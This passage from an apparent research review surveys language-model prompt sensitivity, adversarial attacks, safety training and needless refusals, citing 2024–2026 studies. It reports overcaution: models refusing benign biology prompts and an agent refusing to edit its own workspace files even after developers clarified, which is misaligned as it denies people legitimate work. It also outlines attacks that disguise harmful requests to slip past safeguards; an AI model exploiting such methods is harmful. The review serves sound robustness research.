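Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. Their evidence is strong for average scores but weaker for individual answers. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each dataset under all 12 prompts. The model was consistently right or consistently wrong on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. On the remaining GPQA Diamond questions, nearly half, whether the model was right depended on the wording. These changes mostly cancel in an average, as BERT's did, but a person who asks a question once sees the answer to only one wording.

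### Measurements on models from 2025 and 2026

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models and six open ones on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks. "Spelling" includes typing errors, extra spaces, missing common words and words split or run together. "Padding" means stray quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt. "Added text" includes emotional phrases and descriptions of the person asking.

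| Model | Spelling | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

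Paraphrasing the questions barely lowered any model's score except GPT-5's, perhaps partly because the language model that wrote the paraphrases also tidied up the questions. Padding also did little harm to the two commercial models, but it did a lot of damage to some open models. Every model lost between 6 and 10 points when the questions contained spelling errors. Romanou and colleagues checked that the altered questions still contained the necessary information, but this doesn't show how many points people would lose on them.

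*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also found little effect from paraphrasing in a test of everyday choices. It asked four models questions such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Two other models checked whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning. Across 262 prompts, paraphrasing caused no statistically reliable change in how often the tested models put the animal or person first. Again, this result is about overall rates, which can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions.

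Harmless rewording thus seems to be a much smaller problem than it was in 2023, at least for average scores. But a review, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), cites evidence that models trained to follow instructions still do worse when a valid instruction uses wording that wasn't in their training data.

### Larger models and better-fitted models

Within each family in the table, the loss from spelling errors falls as the models get larger, from 9.3 to 7.5 points for Qwen3 and from 9.4 to 7.1 for Llama 3.1. The loss from padding follows no clear pattern. *FLUKE* (2025) compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on school maths problems with eleven kinds of change. Here are the results for four of them and the average over all eleven, where higher figures mean greater sensitivity.

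| Change | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Punctuation | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Active or passive voice | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Average of all eleven | 10.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 |

Increasing model size from 8 to 70 billion parameters greatly reduced sensitivity to superficial changes, but the largest model was more sensitive than the middle one to seven of the eleven changes. Size helped little with negation, which requires the model to follow the logic of the sentence. Size may also affect which part of a prompt matters most. In two model families, *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) found that smaller models were more sensitive to changes in the second half of the prompt and larger ones to changes in the first.

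Larger models usually fit their training data better too, so these comparisons don't show whether size or fit makes a model more robust. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) comes close to separating the two. It tested models on maths problems in several languages, leaving the text unchanged but splitting it into tokens in an unusual way. Models with 4 to 14 billion parameters were almost equally accurate with the normal split, at 44 to 45%, but the relative loss in accuracy from the unusual split fell from 21.1% to 16.2% as model size increased.

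In the Winograd results, by contrast, the fit improved while model size stayed fixed. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on about 40,000 similar problems raised its accuracy by 19 points and its stability by 16. It remained weakest on passive sentences and inserted relative clauses, both rare in the fine-tuning data. This suggests that a closer fit improves robustness mainly against the kinds of variation in the training examples.

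### Deliberate attacks and safety training

These changes were accidental or random. An attacker looks for the most harmful change, and model size gives less reliable protection against that. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters to classify text, then attacked them automatically. It counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly beforehand, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes did not make it look fragile.

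On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, where all sizes were at least 98% accurate without an attack, a larger model was easier to attack than one about a fiftieth its size. On a third task, judging which of two words was longer, accuracy without an attack rose from 88% to 96% as models got larger, but robustness did not improve. So neither more parameters nor a better fit was enough on its own to make a model more robust.

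Robustness did rise steadily with size in models that had received safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the training, since larger models learned more from each example when trained against attacks. But the larger models needed more computation for the same gain. At every size, doubling the computation for both attack and defence favoured the attacker, though less so for larger models.

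Models can also use more computation by reasoning for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned on the same tests. When the task had an unambiguous rule, such as solving a sum and ignoring a marked passage, longer reasoning often brought the attack success rate close to zero. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks. Unlike adversarial training of image classifiers, longer reasoning also tends to improve ordinary performance, though it requires more computation.

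Longer reasoning helped less with requests for harmful information. Safety policies leave some cases unclear, and attackers could often word a request so that answering it did not clearly break the rules. Zaremba and colleagues also cite a comparison in which models pretrained with more computation were less robust to attempts to obtain harmful answers.

Both o1 models had already received safety training, so the benefit of reasoning may depend on that training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most in models that were already fairly robust. Reasoning can help a model disregard an instruction it should ignore, but it helps less when accidental errors in the prompt make the model misread the question. When Romanou and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step, the average loss from three kinds of spelling and spacing changes fell only from 2.79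 to 2.38 points.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

A model that resists harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones. Suppose a safeguard gives every request a harm score. Scores average 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Refusing everything above 1 stops 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. If attackers can disguise harmful requests so that their scores fall by 1, the safeguard must refuse everything above 0 to stop 84% of the disguised requests, which means refusing half of the harmless ones. If the safeguard separated the two groups better, with averages of 0 and 4 and the same standard deviation, it could refuse everything above 2, stopping 84% of the disguised requests but only 2.3% of the harmless ones.

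Guarding against harmful requests now seems to cause few needless refusals of everyday ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models have little room left to improve on the older tests of needless refusal. Such refusals are much more common in biology, probably because developers fear that models could help someone make a biological weapon. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave several models 36 biology prompts, 12 of them benign, five times each.

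| Model | Refused, benign prompts | Refused, all other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.7% | 100% |

The percentages are rough because there were only 12 benign prompts, but the difference between the two models is large. Reframing the prompts changed Opus 4.7's overall refusal rate by at most 5.6 points, so it is very stable by that measure. But it also hardly distinguishes benign prompts from the rest, much as BERT often ignored the key word in a Winograd schema. By contrast, Amazon Nova Pro refused almost nothing under four of the five framings and 86.7% of the prompts under the fifth, although the underlying requests were the same.

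Safeguards outside the model can have the same effect. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), the system refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions about diagnosing rare diseases, while Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused none. The refusals contained no text, which suggests that a filter blocked the questions before the model began to answer, so the model itself may be no more cautious than its predecessors. Medical questions can measure how often such a filter blocks legitimate requests, but not how many dangerous ones it stops.

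Needless refusals can also stop a model from doing ordinary work. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a test of AI agents on research tasks, reports that during development Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook the files in its own workspace for untrusted code and refused to edit them. The developers added a paragraph to every agent's prompt explaining that the files belonged to the agent, but Opus 4.7 still refused in one of the final runs.
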